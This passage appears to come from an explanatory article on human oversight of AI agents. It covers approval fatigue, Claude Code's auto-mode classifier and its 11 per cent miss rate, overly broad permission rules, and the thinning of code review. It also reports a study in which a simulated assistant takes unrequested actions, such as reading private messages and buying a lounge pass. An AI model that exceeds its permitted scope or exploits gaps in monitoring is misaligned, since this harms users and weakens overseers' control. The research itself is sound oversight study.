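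The improvement took more help than it appears to, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of the tasks. The simulated user was a language model, so it didn't get bored or skip plans. The result shows that good information improves an agent's work, but not that a busy person would provide it.

### While the agent works

During the run, the manager can see the current action and the log so far. Pausing the run prevents the next action but doesn't undo the last one. The manager can often restore an overwritten file from a backup, and can delete a calendar entry if nobody has relied on it, but can't take back a sent email.

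Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that ran on Anthropic's models, nearly half of them in software engineering, a model classified about 0.8 per cent as irreversible. But if each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain tasks. The manager's run has at least nine, while a run that only reads contracts may have none.

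Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who have completed 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

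That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people let pass.

Watching an agent closely also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites, including sites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. The common split-screen layout also made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

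Constant watching also uses up the time the agent is supposed to save. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets at the same time. Many said they would want to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Some who had looked away found it hard to work out afterwards what the agent had done.

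### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt lets the user look away until the agent needs a decision. But early versions of Claude Code required approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

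The 97 per cent approval rate is only weak evidence of this, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

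The decline within sessions supports the fatigue explanation. The overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

Some prompts are hard to judge even for a fully alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt may show a short command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the user's files.

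The prompt "Send email to Linden Cleaning?" has the same weakness. The recipient is correct and the wording is polite, so approving it seems reasonable to the manager. A better prompt would say that the action can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. The prompt should also show the contract passage that the email is based on. If that passage were section 9, which fixes the charges for the whole term, the manager would have a good chance of catching the mistake before the email went out.

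### Asking less often

One remedy is for the agent to ask the user only about consequential actions. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll through a page without asking, but has to ask before uploading a file. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

People disagree about which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Half of the 12 participants thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need it, while two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. An action that looks harmless can also lead to a serious one later. Writing "Up to 3% a year" in a cell is easy to reverse, so the agent wouldn't ask for approval, but that value led to the email.

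Another remedy is batching, in which one decision covers many actions. The agent might show all nine emails on one screen, or the user might approve a type of action for the whole session or set a permanent rule. A single screen would let the manager compare the emails, but if there were 90, the manager would be as likely to click "Approve all" without reading them as to click through 90 separate prompts.

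Permanent rules can be too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so they allowed practically everything.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared permission rules with approval prompts in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for participants to decide. A third group set rules in advance for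 spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approving every action | Model checks first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules offered less protection than approving every action, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent had to prompt them before acting. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

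Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because a person can decide on the spot that $12 travel insurance is a good idea. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial randomization, which weakens the comparison. Still, people who approved every action did much better here than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. The experiments differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that the wording and number of prompts matter.

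The third remedy, automated pre-screening, has a model check actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode does this and became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The model blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so it may soon affect many people who don't write code.

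Auto mode's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic's account doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check wrongly blocked in the study, which is needed to interpret the detection rate.

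The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. A safety check also doesn't establish that the work is right. An email to a supplier is neither destructive nor unusual, and the manager had asked for it. Pre-screening doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

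### Reviewing what comes back

The manager has the most information once the agent has finished, including the files, the log and the contracts. But steps are harder to undo by then, because later steps may depend on them and people outside the company may have acted on an email. There is also more to check at once, and fully checking the table alone takes more than three times as long as the agent's whole run.

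Several Magentic-UI users checked the agent's work only if something in the result looked wrong. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Another saw that it had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers catch faults in an agent's finished work. The 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

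Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of cases. Some may have noticed a fault without managing to fix it, so the share they detected could be slightly higher.

Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of agents did no better than others. In interviews with 12 other people, one admitted paying little attention to an agent's steps as long as the result worked.

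Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. When they fixed the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of careful review could therefore rate less careful reviews as more careful.

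A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Passing tests can reassure people in real work too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A workbook that opens without error messages could reassure the manager in the same way.

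### Twice as many pull requests

Software companies keep unusually good records of how they review work. A programmer proposes a change to the company's code by submitting a pull request, which shows the change as a diff. Colleagues can comment on it before someone merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it with another pull request.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers each submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Other things also changed over the same period, so the researchers' conservative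 estimate of the increase associated with AI use is lower, at 1.46 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without a comment.

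The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew, to 3.1 times its initial level. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review and 39 received a written comment. Later there were 310, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 received a comment. People did more substantive reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that no colleague had reviewed grew about ninefold.

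Reviewers didn't seem especially lenient with AI-written code. At this company, it drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other code after adjusting for the author, month and size of the change, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people, although they were merged faster.

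Other evidence points to less review overall. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. AI-written ones were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for the weight of individual contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

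### What a flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly despite the thinner review, according to He and colleagues. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, since the automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors people used to find, but the revert rate can't establish this.

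To revert a change, someone first has to notice that it is faulty. The revert rate is therefore roughly

share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone notices and reverts

If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and people revert half of the faulty ones, the revert rate is 2 per cent. It stays at 2 per cent if the faulty share doubles to 8 per cent and people revert only a quarter of those. Less thorough review could cause both shifts, because it lets more faults through and leaves fewer people who know the code well enough to recognise a fault later.

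People can also repair a fault without reverting the change. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same codebase. This is mildly reassuring, but a fault may take longer to appear, or someone else may fix it.

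The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the code had started failing widely, customers and colleagues would have noticed, and reverts should have risen sharply. The rates are much weaker evidence against less noticeable faults, such as a calculation that is wrong for a few customers or code that will be hard to change next year. The merge rate is even less informative, because a pull request counts as merged whether the reviewer read every line or none.

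A company could learn more by having experienced engineers review a random sample of merged pull requests, without telling them which ones a human had already reviewed. Comparing the number of faults in the reviewed and unreviewed changes would give some idea of how many faults the missing reviews would have caught, provided the comparison allowed for differences in the size and difficulty of the changes. However, this would take up the time of engineers who are already short of it.
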